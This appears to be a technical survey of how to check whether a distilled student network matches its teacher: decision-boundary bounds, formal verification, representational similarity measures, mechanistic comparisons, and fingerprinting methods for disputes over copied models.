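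For a network that meets these conditions, the boundary contains nearly all the information about the function. Exactly matching decision regions would be strong evidence that a student of the same architecture computed the same function up to the scale of its logits. Agreement on ordinary test images is much weaker evidence, because the recovery relies on specially chosen inputs. Most students also have a different architecture from their teacher and match its regions only approximately.

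### A bound on the distance between boundaries

For approximate matches, one can instead try to prove an upper limit on the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between the two boundaries. For every point on the teacher's boundary, take the distance to the nearest point on the student's boundary, and keep the largest of these distances. Then do the same starting from the student's boundary. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two results:

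H(T, S) = max{ sup over t in T of d(t, S), sup over s in S of d(s, T) }

Here T and S are the teacher's and student's boundaries, d(t, S) is the distance from the point t to the nearest point of S, and "sup" is the largest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest. Both directions, from T to S and from S to T, are necessary. If the teacher's boundary is a straight line and the student's is the same line plus a tiny circle 5 units away, every point on the teacher's boundary is also on the student's, so the distance from T to S is 0. The distance from S to T is about 5 because of the circle, and so the Hausdorff distance is also about 5.

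Hamman and colleagues proved an upper limit for two-class networks whose outputs change continuously with the input. They consider pairs that consist of an input and a slightly altered version to which the teacher gives the other label, such as "I loved the movie" and "I hated the movie". The theorem has three premises:

1. The two inputs in each pair are at most a distance α apart.
2. The student's output equals the teacher's on both inputs of every pair.
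3. Every point on either network's boundary is within ε of a place where that boundary crosses the line between the two inputs of some pair.

It concludes that H(T, S) ≤ α + ε.

The proof starts from any point on the teacher's boundary. By premise 3, the teacher's boundary crosses the line between some pair of inputs within ε of that point. The student also labels these two inputs differently, so its boundary crosses the same line, at most α from the teacher's crossing. The student's boundary is therefore at most α + ε from the starting point. The same argument works from the student's boundary to the teacher's. If α = 0.2 and ε = 0.3, no point on either boundary is more than 0.5 from the other boundary.

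Premise 1 is plausible if the alterations are small. For text, the distance is between embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. Hamman and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change each text as little as possible and checked that the teacher's label had changed. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the closest possible alteration, so α may be larger than necessary.

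Distilled students often fail to match their teachers even on the training data, which makes premise 2 look unrealistic, but the proof only needs the student to give each pair the same two labels as the teacher. Their probabilities can differ. One can also discard the pairs that the student labels differently, though the remaining crossings may then be further apart, which increases ε.

Premise 3 is much harder to satisfy. Suppose a flat piece of boundary has sides of length 1, and ε is 0.1. If the input has two numbers, this piece is a line segment, and five evenly spaced crossings cover it. If the input has ten numbers, the piece has nine dimensions, and each crossing covers a volume of at most about 3.3 × 10⁻⁹, so covering it takes at least 300 million crossings. Hamman and colleagues trained their students on between 4 and 256 pairs. With so few pairs, ε must be large unless the relevant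 part of the boundary has very few dimensions.

Premise 3 also assumes part of what one would like to prove, namely that the student has no extra boundary far from every pair. A student with an extra circle of boundary far from the pairs can match the teacher on all of them, so the circle can't be detected from its outputs on the pairs. Without the assumption about the student's boundary, the proof still shows that every point on the teacher's boundary has a student boundary point within α + ε, but it doesn't rule out other student boundaries.

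The experiments with language models mainly measured accuracy, which doesn't test the bound directly, because a more accurate student doesn't necessarily have a boundary within a known distance of its teacher's. On IMDB film reviews, Hamman and colleagues compared a student trained on eight reviews with one trained on four reviews paired with their altered versions. Accuracy was 71.4% without the pairs and 83.5% with them. With 512 texts, accuracy was slightly lower with pairs, at 91.3% compared with 91.7%.

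Kehelella and Dutta (2026) extended the bound in *COFFEQA* to models that answer questions about a passage. They defined the boundary as the set of passage embeddings for which a model assigns equal probability to the original answer and a chosen alternative. The premises and the limit of α + ε are otherwise the same. They described exact agreement between student and teacher as an idealised condition. In their experiments with T5 language models, the average word overlap between the student's and teacher's answers (the F1 score) was 68.5 out of 100 with ordinary distillation and 71.5 with their method. These scores come from test questions rather than the training pairs, but they show how far the students were from copying the teacher exactly.

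Kehelella and Dutta also found that inputs near the boundary can be poor training data on their own. They distilled students on sets of 100 questions, grouped by the gap between the teacher's two most likely choices for each word. Students trained on the questions with the smallest gaps gave exactly the right answer 56.9% of the time, compared with about 67% for the other groups. This does not necessarily contradict the theorem that points near the boundary are the most informative, because that theorem is about linear models and assumes that the teacher's probabilities are correct, whereas a language model's uncertain answers may often be wrong.

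### Proving that two networks agree on a region

A formal verifier analyses the weights of both networks, so it needs no assumption about how well the student copied its teacher. In the usual task, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines it, the verifier tries to prove that a single network gives every input in a small region around an image the same label as the image. To compare two networks, it tries to prove that they agree on the label of every input in the region.

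A verifier can check whether two networks agree on a region by searching for a counterexample, an input in the region that they label differently. If it proves that no counterexample exists, the networks agree on the whole region. Otherwise it returns an input on which they differ. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses this approach to check whether part of a network computes the same function as a simple program. An ordinary search for adversarial examples can also find differences, but failing to find any doesn't prove that the networks agree.

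One complete method for ReLU networks checks every combination of units being on or off. Within each combination, the logits are linear functions of the input, so standard methods can determine whether the labels ever differ. But 50 hidden units have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵, so verifiers often calculate bounds that cover many combinations at once.

Bounding each network separately can give a very loose bound on the difference between them. Suppose a unit in the teacher computes x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the corresponding unit in the student computes 0.98x + 0.01, which lies between −0.97 and 0.99. From these ranges alone, the teacher's value minus the student's could be anywhere between −1.99 and 1.97. But both networks receive the same x, so the difference is 0.02x − 0.01, which lies between −0.03 and 0.01.

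Differential verification tracks the difference between two networks' values through the layers, along with the values themselves. Applying ReLU to both values can't increase the difference between them. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a version that uses zonotopes, sets consisting of a centre point and several independent ranges of movement around it. One zonotope contains the possible values of the first network, another those of the second, and a third the difference. In an example with two identical networks, the third zonotope is tight enough to prove that the outputs are equal, while separate bounds on each network are too loose.

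A bound on the difference between logits can then prove that the labels match. Suppose no logit of the student differs from the teacher's by more than τ. The student's logit for the teacher's top class can be at most τ lower than the teacher's, and any other logit at most τ higher, so the student must choose the same label if the teacher's top logit leads by more than 2τ. For the earlier cat picture, the teacher's logits for cat and fox were 3.58 and 2.30, a lead of 1.28. The student must also choose cat if τ is 0.5, but might choose fox if τ is 0.7. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this rule to transfer guarantees from a pruned network, one with some of its weights removed, to the original.

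The rule can't prove agreement at the teacher's boundary, where the lead is zero. Tighter bounds wouldn't help if the student's boundary is even slightly displaced, because some inputs between the two boundaries get different labels. For a region that includes part of the boundary, a verifier will therefore almost always show that a distilled student isn't equivalent to its teacher. A more useful guarantee is that the two agree wherever the teacher's lead exceeds 2τ, which confines disagreement to a zone around the boundary.

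### How hard the proof can be

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that finding an input to which two ReLU networks give different labels is NP-complete, even within a region bounded by flat surfaces. Proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can therefore solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the networks. These are worst-case results, so a verifier may still finish quickly on a particular teacher and student, especially if the region is small and few units switch on or off within it.

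Comparing whole functions can be easier than comparing labels on a region. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a polynomial-time procedure that decides whether two sets of weights produce the same function. It works when the first hidden layer is no wider than the input, apart from exceptional choices of weights. The procedure checks whether the first-layer weights match up to order and scale, then accounts for any unit whose switching point the next layer hides. It tests only whether the functions are identical, so it would reject a student that differs slightly from its teacher but gives nearly all the same labels.

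Proofs about weights also assume exact arithmetic, as *Towards Verifiable Transformers* points out, whereas computers round the numbers in a network. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Reordering hidden units can change the order of such sums, so even this symmetry may not hold exactly on a computer. The errors are usually tiny, but they can change the label of an input close enough to the boundary.

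Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some pairs of networks differ on inputs that no one can find efficiently by querying the networks without inspecting their weights.

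## Comparing what happens inside the networks

Researchers who have both networks' weights can also compare the activations between input and output. This comparison is useful for interpretability researchers, who try to explain how networks arrive at their outputs. If a student matches its teacher because it computes its outputs in the same way, an explanation of the teacher should also hold for the student. Otherwise, researchers have to study each network separately.

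### Centred kernel alignment

Comparing activations unit by unit doesn't work, because reordering or rescaling hidden units can leave a network's function unchanged. A common alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. To calculate its simplest version, one runs both networks on the same inputs and records the activations of one layer from each. This gives two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's average,

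CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score lies between 0 and 1. It is high if pairs of inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other.

CKA does not change when the activations are rotated or reflected (which includes reordering the units), when they are all multiplied by the same number, or when a constant is added to any unit. It does change when some units are stretched more than others. Suppose that on four images, network P has two units with activations a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1). Network Q has units with activations 10a and b, and network R has a single unit with activations a. The CKA between P and Q is only 0.71, although Q's next layer could cancel the factor of 10 by using smaller weights. The CKA between Q and R is above 0.9999, because 10a accounts for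 99% of the variance in Q. Yet R lacks b completely, so it can't produce the correct labels if they depend on b.

A high CKA doesn't guarantee similar outputs. Stanton and colleagues found that starting a student from its teacher's initial weights raised their CKA but not their agreement.

Another measure, the mean canonical correlation (mCCA), is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation of the activations. It finds the weighted sums of units, one from each network, that correlate most strongly with each other, repeats this with sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. P and Q score 1. As Klabunde and colleagues point out, if there are fewer inputs than units, an invertible linear transformation can turn almost any set of activations into any other, so the measure needs many inputs.

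### Close probabilities, different representations

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines what a network's probabilities reveal about its last hidden layer. For an input x, this layer produces a list of m numbers, f(x). Each class k has its own list of m weights, gₖ, and its logit is the dot product f(x) · gₖ. If two such networks give equal probabilities on every input, and their activations and weights span all m dimensions, then an invertible linear transformation turns one network's f(x) into the other's. The mCCA between their last hidden layers is then 1, though their earlier layers can still differ.

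This guarantee fails if the probabilities are only close. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two networks can be arbitrarily small even though no linear transformation relates their last layers. With m = 2, the class weights are like spokes of length ρ on a wheel. For a picture of a cat, f(x) points roughly along the cat spoke. A second network has the same spokes but assigns the classes to them in a different order, so cat might be next to truck instead of fox. Both networks choose cat but differ in which class comes second. As ρ grows, the probability of the second class shrinks towards zero, so this difference barely affects the KL divergence. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mCCA never exceeded 0.001.

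Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in ResNet-18 networks they trained on CIFAR-10 with only two units in the last hidden layer. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one network, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two networks had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but an mCCA of only 0.55. This pair shows that equally good networks can differ internally. It doesn't show the same for networks with nearly equal output probabilities, because the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1.

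The rearranged wheel should also affect the decision boundary. In the first network, an image can change gradually from cat to fox without entering a third class. In the second, the cat and fox spokes aren't neighbours, so f(x) has to cross other classes' sectors or pass exactly through the centre. A search between the two classes could therefore reveal the difference even if the networks agree on every photograph. The effect may be weaker in more than two dimensions, because many more pairs of classes can share a border.

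### A guarantee from logits

Small probabilities matter more if one compares logits. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, define the logit distance d by

d² = average over inputs of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

Here u(x) and u′(x) are the two networks' logits, shifted so that each network's logits average zero. Suppose a teacher gives cat, fox and dog the probabilities 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001, and the student swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only about 0.005, but the logits for fox and dog each differ by 2.9 between the two networks, so d is about 4.2.

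Nielsen and colleagues proved that

mCCA ≥ 1 − d² / (m · μ)

where μ is the variance of one network's logits in the direction in which they vary least, among the m directions available to them. If m = 50 and μ = 0.2, a d² of 1 guarantees an mCCA of at least 0.9, but a d² of 10 guarantees nothing.

The theorem covers only the last hidden layer, which must have the same number of units, m, in both networks. The logits must also vary in m independent directions, which requires more classes than units. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, which has 512 units in that layer and 10 classes. Language models usually qualify, because each of their tens of thousands of tokens is a class. The paper also bounds a stricter measure of difference that takes the class weights into account. This bound requires the weights to be in "general position", meaning that the differences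 between the weights of any m + 1 classes span all m dimensions.

A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no probability falls below some τ, but the limit is loose:

d² ≤ 4(log τ)² / τ · KL

With τ = 0.001, a divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that d² is at most 191, a bound far too large for the first theorem to be useful in the example above.

To test whether this matters in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained students to minimise either the KL divergence or the differences between logits. One dataset was CIFAR-100, for which the last hidden layer had 50 units. The other contained synthetic pictures of 33 kinds of bird, each with one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour. The teachers for the bird dataset learned both the species and the attribute. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses weighted sums of activations, to recover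 the attribute from each student's last hidden layer.

| Quantity minimised | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 mCCA | Bird species accuracy | Bird attribute accuracy | Bird mCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.515 | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Absolute logit differences | 49.2% | 0.767 | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Squared logit differences | 49.3% | 0.763 | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The bird teachers recognised 91% of species, and a probe recovered 92% of attributes from their activations. A student trained on KL divergence could classify species slightly better than its teacher, but a probe on the student's activations did little better than guessing (3%). The student might still encode the attributes in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

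The bird students don't isolate the effect in the 2025 theorem, because those trained on KL divergence matched the teacher's outputs less well than those trained on logits, even when measured by KL divergence. On CIFAR-100, it is unclear how much of the 0.515 came from the teacher, since the comparison didn't include an independent student. Distillation at a high temperature approximately matches logits, so it should preserve more of the teacher's representation than these KL results suggest.

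### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can study whole algorithms when the task is small. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, so that sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, and two networks that answer all of them correctly have the same decision regions.

Many of these networks represent the numbers as points on a circle. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. In what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is equivalent to 30 degrees, the position of 1. In the Pizza algorithm, it takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the network identifies the sum from that line. For example,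 the midpoint of 10 and 3 is on the same line as the midpoint of 6 and 7, but the first is at 0.26 of the radius and the second is at 0.97.

For the number c as a possible answer to a + b, each circle contributes these logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The constant w is 2πk/59, where the whole number k sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both logits are largest when c is the correct sum, but the extra factor in the Pizza formula makes confidence depend on a − b. With k = 1, this factor is 1 when a = b and about 0.03 when a and b differ by 29. Networks compensate for this by combining circles with different spacings.

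Zhong and colleagues matched one network to the Pizza algorithm and the other to the Clock algorithm. They could tell the networks apart from the logits, but not from the labels. In the Pizza network, which used constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits of an isolated circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. The researchers also measured how much the correct answer's logit varied among inputs with the same a − b, relative to its overall variation. This ratio was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network, which used ordinary attention.

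A later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), disputes that Clock and Pizza are separate algorithms. It examined the same Clock network and found the midpoints characteristic of Pizza in the first layer after attention. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of its units. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the distributions of unit activity were also very similar under constant and ordinary attention, although the small difference was statistically significant. The paper concludes that the pure Clock algorithm is possible but doesn't arise naturally. The differences Zhong and colleagues measured may therefore be differences of degree.

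*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a shared method at a more abstract level. Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining these sets leaves only one number. In one Pizza network, for example, a unit that responded strongly to a number also responded to numbers 4 higher or lower. Whether two networks have "the same mechanism" therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks use a four-dimensional representation when they receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. The two-dimensional representation is a simplified projection of the four-dimensional one, so they treat both as members of one family.

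### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the outputs match much more fully. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel draws a picture of the network's output for the whole grid of inputs. One can also draw each hidden unit's activations as a picture.

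The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same architecture and new random weights, then trained it to match the first network's colour at every pixel. This is a form of distillation, and the second skull looks the same as the first.

The two networks' hidden units look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and some units correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output contains a symmetric skull, and many units have irregular, fine-grained patterns.

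Because of this difference, two networks that now give the same outputs may respond very differently to editing or further training. Adjusting a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while in the trained network it distorts the picture incoherently. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples they show but published the full set. They also considered whether the trained network had the same features in a rotated form, which pictures of individual units would miss. Combining units in other ways and changing the weights in random directions still produced disorder.

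In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) obtained contrasting internals with ordinary gradient training, without an evolved teacher like the skull network. They trained two networks to draw a butterfly and, for one of them, added a loss term that rewarded activations a separate network could easily compress. The pictures were nearly identical, but the activations of the network with the extra term followed the butterfly's structure more closely.

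### Exposing mechanisms with altered inputs

If two networks compute different functions, their outputs must differ on some input, so testing the networks in these examples on a wider set of inputs could reveal many differences in mechanism. For instance, one could compare the colours the skull networks give to points beyond the picture's edge. But this won't reveal every difference in mechanism, because some ReLU networks with different internals compute exactly the same function. A difference in output also doesn't necessarily mean a different method, because two networks can use the same method with slightly different weights.

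Well-chosen inputs can still show what a network relies on. Wu, Lubana and colleagues define mechanisms by behaviour in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2024). For example, if changing the background of an image changes the label the network predicts, the network relies on the background. By this definition, a student shares its teacher's mechanisms if the two respond alike to such changes, even if their internal computations differ.

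Wu and colleagues' main experiment used images with three possible cues to the class: a CIFAR-10 photograph, a picture of clothing attached to it, and the position of a box of random pixels. They used seven datasets, one for each combination of at least one cue. They paired every teacher dataset with every distillation dataset, giving 49 pairs, and tested the ResNet-18 students on all seven datasets.

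With ordinary distillation, the students tended to learn the simplest cue. If the box was present in both training sets, they learned it almost perfectly and largely ignored the photograph. A student could also learn a cue that its teacher had never used. When the teacher had learned the box, and the distillation images contained both the box and the clothing, the student could learn to classify by the clothing alone. On those images, the teacher's outputs are consistent with either cue, so the student can match them without learning the one the teacher uses.

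Wu and colleagues also tried a loss that matches how the two networks' outputs respond to small changes in the input. It made students slightly less likely to learn cues found only in the distillation data. Contrastive distillation brought the students' outputs closest to the teacher's across the tests, but reduced their accuracy by around 40% within the fixed training time.

In another experiment, the student had to learn a hard rule about strings of bits, and some of its training examples also contained an easy shortcut. The teacher used only the hard rule. Students learned that rule unless every distillation example contained the shortcut. Even a few examples that separate two mechanisms can therefore matter, both in training a student and in testing it.

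### Circuits after distillation

Other researchers have looked directly for the teacher's internal mechanisms. A circuit is a small set of a network's components that performs a task. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared circuits in GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, and DistilGPT-2, its six-layer distilled student. The main task was to continue a sequence of numbers scattered through a text. To find each circuit, they replaced the activations of one component at a time with averages from scrambled prompts. They kept a component in the circuit if replacing its activations reduced the model's preference for the correct number over a wrong one by at least 20%.

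This preference, measured as the difference between the two numbers' logits, was 6.12 in the teacher and 3.75 in the student. Disabling everything outside the circuit lowered it by about 19% in the teacher and 20% in the student. Disabling the circuit instead lowered it to −0.28 in the teacher and −0.31 in the student, so the circuits were necessary for the task in both models.

Compared with the teacher, the student combined several functions in single components, relied more on fewer components, and had no counterpart to one of the teacher's components, which detected related items earlier in the sequence. Haskins and Adams found similar patterns in two other pairs of models, one of which was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion.

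These results don't show that equal outputs can come from different circuits, because the outputs differ too. A logit difference of 6.12 makes the correct number about 450 times as likely as the wrong one, while 3.75 makes it about 43 times as likely. The surviving circuits are also weak evidence that training one model to match another's outputs transfers its mechanisms. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), which examines the same two models, notes that DistilGPT-2 started with the weights of every other GPT-2 layer, so some shared components may be left over from this copying. Training a six-layer model from the same starting weights without the distillation loss would separate the effects of copying and distillation.

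*Circuit Distillation* (2025) includes a different control. It teaches a 1-billion-parameter Llama model particular circuits from an 8-billion-parameter one, and pairs components of the student's circuit with components of the teacher's. Before and after distillation, it compares the CKA of these pairs with the CKA between the same student components and other parts of the teacher's circuit. If distillation transfers a specific mechanism, CKA should rise more for the intended pairs than for the others.

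### Applying an explanation of the teacher to the student

Close agreement between decision boundaries lets a researcher extend some claims about behaviour from the teacher to the student. Suppose the teacher ignores the background of a photograph, and the student still gives the same labels as the teacher when the researcher swaps backgrounds. The researcher can then say that the student also ignores the background on images of this kind. Agreement on unaltered photographs would not be enough, because the student might be relying on backgrounds that happen to match the objects.

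The researcher can't conclude that the same components are responsible, or that a probe, an edit or further training will have the same effect on both networks. Testing these claims requires intervening on each network, for example by disabling the supposed counterparts and comparing how the outputs change. An independent student is useful here too, because networks trained separately on the same task may develop similar circuits.

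If two networks give different outputs for even one input, they compute different functions, so their computations must differ somewhere, even if only in the size of one weight. Equal outputs on every possible input would show that two networks perform essentially the same computation, but only if they have the same architecture and are among the ReLU networks whose weights are determined by the function they compute, except for the order and scale of hidden units.

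## Disputes over copied models

A company that suspects a competitor of copying its classifier usually can't inspect the competitor's weights, but it can send inputs to the competitor's service and compare the labels with its own. The competitor's model might be a stolen copy that was trained further or compressed, or a student trained on the original's outputs. A match is evidence of copying only if it is closer than one would expect from an independently trained model.

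### Boundary fingerprints

Accurate models agree on most ordinary test images whether or not one derives from the other. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) therefore uses inputs just past the decision boundary of the owner's model, where an independent model rarely gives the same label. These inputs and the labels the owner's model gives them form its fingerprint.

In the best-performing version, the search for each input starts from a training image that the owner's model assigns to some class i. The target class j is the one with the lowest logit. The search then changes the image to minimise

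ReLU(zᵢ − zⱼ + k) + ReLU(maxₜ zₜ − zᵢ)

where z stands for the logits and the maximum covers all classes except i and j. The first term is zero once j leads i by at least k, and the second is zero as long as no other class is ahead of i. Suppose k is 2 and the logits for cat, truck and dog are 5, 3 and 4. The total is 4. When the search has moved the logits to 4, 6 and 3.5, the total is 0 and the search stops. The image now lies slightly inside the truck region, near its border with cat. A larger k moves the image further in, which makes both derived and independent models more likely to call it a truck.

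The owner sends 100 such inputs to the suspect model and calculates the match rate, the share of labels that agree with the owner's. Cao and colleagues made derived models by fine-tuning, partly retraining or pruning the owner's model, and compared them with independent models.

| Dataset | Owner's model | Match rates of derived models | Match rates of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 71–100% (15 models) | 0–9% (80 models) |
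| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual network | 99–100% (14 models) | 0–2% (80 models) |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 90–100% (10 models) | 0–1% (10 models) |

The two groups' match rates never overlapped, even though 50 of the independent models on each CIFAR dataset had the owner's architecture. Cao and colleagues conclude that networks trained from different starting values have substantially different boundaries, but small differences could also produce the low match rates. If an independent network's boundary lies only slightly further from the original cat picture, the network still labels the altered image a cat, which counts as a mismatch. A match rate near zero is good evidence against a lightly modified copy, but it doesn't measure how far apart the boundaries are.

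All the derived models in this experiment started from the owner's weights, but a distilled student usually doesn't. Cao and colleagues didn't test distillation but suggested it might defeat the fingerprint.

### How much a match is worth

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often derived models produce a given match rate than independent models do. Suppose that match rates follow a normal distribution, and that derived models match the owner's model on 90% of inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The suspect model also matches on 90%. If independent models average 85% with the same standard deviation, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6. If they average 40%, the ratio is about 780, even with a standard deviation of 15 points.

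The probability that a model was copied also depends on how likely copying was before the comparison. If one in 100 comparable models is a copy, the 90% match raises the probability of copying from 1% to 1.6% in the first case and to 89% in the second.

Sending more inputs to the suspect model can make weak evidence look strong. If every derived model matched on exactly 90% of inputs and every independent model on exactly 85%, a match on 900 of 1,000 inputs would favour copying by about 54,000 to 1. But independent models' match rates vary, and in the first case about one in six would match on 90% or more. Extra inputs measure the suspect's match rate more precisely, but estimating how many independent models reach that rate requires testing more of them.

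None of the 50 retrained ResNet-20 networks matched on more than 9% of the fingerprint. By the same calculation as for a test set without disagreements, up to about 6% of such networks could still exceed 9%. So if every derived model passes the test, the count alone guarantees a likelihood ratio of only about 17 for a suspect that also passes. The true ratio is probably much higher, because the gap between 9% and 71% is wide.

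The independent models also have to resemble what the suspect model's developer could realistically have built without copying. If that developer used the same public dataset as the owner, the independent models should be trained on it too.

### Decision distance vectors

A fingerprint of labels works only if the two models have the same classes. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *ModelDiff*, avoided this restriction by comparing outputs within each model. They paired each normal image with an adversarial version and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between the model's two outputs. The list of these distances is the model's decision distance vector. The similarity score for two models is the cosine between their vectors.

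Li and colleagues illustrate this with three image pairs. The distances are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for model f, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for model g, and 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 for model h. The score is 0.998 for f and g, and 0.64 for f and h. Because distances are never negative, the second score is well above zero even though f and h react very differently. Two long vectors with independent entries distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 would have a score of about 0.75.

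The ModelDiff paper reports a test on 144 pairs of related image classifiers. A result counted as correct if the related pair scored higher than all 71 pairs in which one of the two models had been replaced with an unrelated one. ModelDiff was correct for 132 pairs (91.7%). All 12 failures were distilled students that had a different architecture from the original and were trained only on its outputs. ModelDiff recognised all 12 distilled students that had the original's architecture and had also learned from its internal activations. The two groups differed in both architecture and training, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. However, if a company distilled a competitor's model through a public service, the copy would usually be like the 12 students that ModelDiff missed.

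To decide whether a score is high enough, Li and colleagues recommend scoring several independent reference models and using the highest score as the threshold. With n reference models, another independent model of the same kind has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring higher than all of them. Four reference models therefore give a false-positive rate of 20%, and a rate of 1% requires 99 reference models.

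### Combining distance and labels

Tang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Model Lineage Closeness Analysis*, presented a measure at the 2025 AAAI conference that uses distances to the boundary as well as labels. For each image, they move in a direction given by the gradient of the owner's model and record how far they have to go before each model's label changes. An image counts as a match if the two models agree on the label both before and after the change. The score is

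s = (1 − d) · M

where M is the share of images that match and d is the average difference between the two distances on those images. If 80 of 100 images match and the distances differ by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. When both boundaries are close to the images, d has to be small, so M largely determines the score.

Tang and colleagues' measure resembles the gap along a shared line that Tramèr and colleagues measured, but it leaves out images on which the models disagree from the start. They also remove images that fail to match even for lightly modified copies, and images that match for independent models. They used 24 separate models to choose a threshold of 0.35, then compared their measure with earlier ones on 198 pairs of models.

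| Method | Distilled models recognised (of 14) | Other derived models recognised (of 112) | Independent models wrongly flagged (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| ModelDiff | 14 | 112 | 51 |
| Tang and colleagues | 9 | 112 | 0 |

The new measure was right for 193 pairs (97%), and all five errors involved distilled models. Its overall accuracy was high partly because few of the pairs involved distillation. The distilled models were also of the easier kind, with the same architecture as the original and access to its internal activations during training. Tang and colleagues plotted the boundaries of the five models that the measure missed and found large differences from the originals. A low score can therefore describe two boundaries accurately and still lead to the wrong conclusion about where a model came from.

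The comparison is unfair to the older methods in two ways. Tang and colleagues generated IPGuard's inputs with a different search from the original. They also gave ModelDiff a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of one based on reference models. Unrelated vectors can easily score above 0.5, so the fixed threshold probably explains many of ModelDiff's 51 false positives.

### False claims of ownership

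Even a valid similarity score isn't enough to determine who copied whom. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ModelDiff can't distinguish a teacher from its student, so a thief could use it to accuse the original owner. Two models can also resemble each other because both derive from a third. When Tang and colleagues made models by separately modifying one source, those models scored lower with each other than with the source, but still clearly higher than unrelated models. Two companies that had fine-tuned the same public model could therefore each find apparent evidence against the other.

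A dishonest accuser could also choose inputs that many models label alike. When Cao and colleagues made CIFAR-10 fingerprints with a simple one-step adversarial attack instead of IPGuard's search, one independent VGG-16 network matched on 78% of inputs, while one derived network matched on only 74%. An accuser who reported the 78% without testing other independent models could make an innocent developer look guilty. Adversarial examples made against several networks at once could be even more misleading, because other networks are more likely to give them the intended label.

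An owner can make a claim of copying more credible by registering the model and its fingerprint with a neutral party before any dispute. This shows that the owner didn't tailor the fingerprint's inputs to the suspect model. The neutral party could then run the same inputs on independent models to check whether the inputs are distinctive.

### Language models

The methods above don't carry over directly to language models, which choose each token of an answer from tens of thousands of possibilities rather than a short list of labels. The choice is usually random, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Li and colleagues tested ModelDiff only on convolutional networks.

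Multiple-choice questions give language models a fixed set of classes, but shared mistakes on them are weak evidence of copying. Goel and colleagues found, using CAPA, that language models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate. An investigator therefore needs to check whether the suspected copy's mistakes are more similar to the original's than those of independent models with similar accuracy.

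A different approach tests whether two services run exactly the same model by sending both the same prompts many times and comparing how often each answer appears. Suppose that, when asked to name a colour, one service answers "blue" 300 times out of 1,000 and the other 360 times. If both gave that answer with the same probability, a difference at least this large would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so the services probably differ in their model or settings. The test can expose a provider that has secretly substituted a cheaper model. It is little help in detecting distillation, because a student rarely reproduces its teacher's probabilities exactly, so enough samples will show a difference even when one model was distilled from the other.

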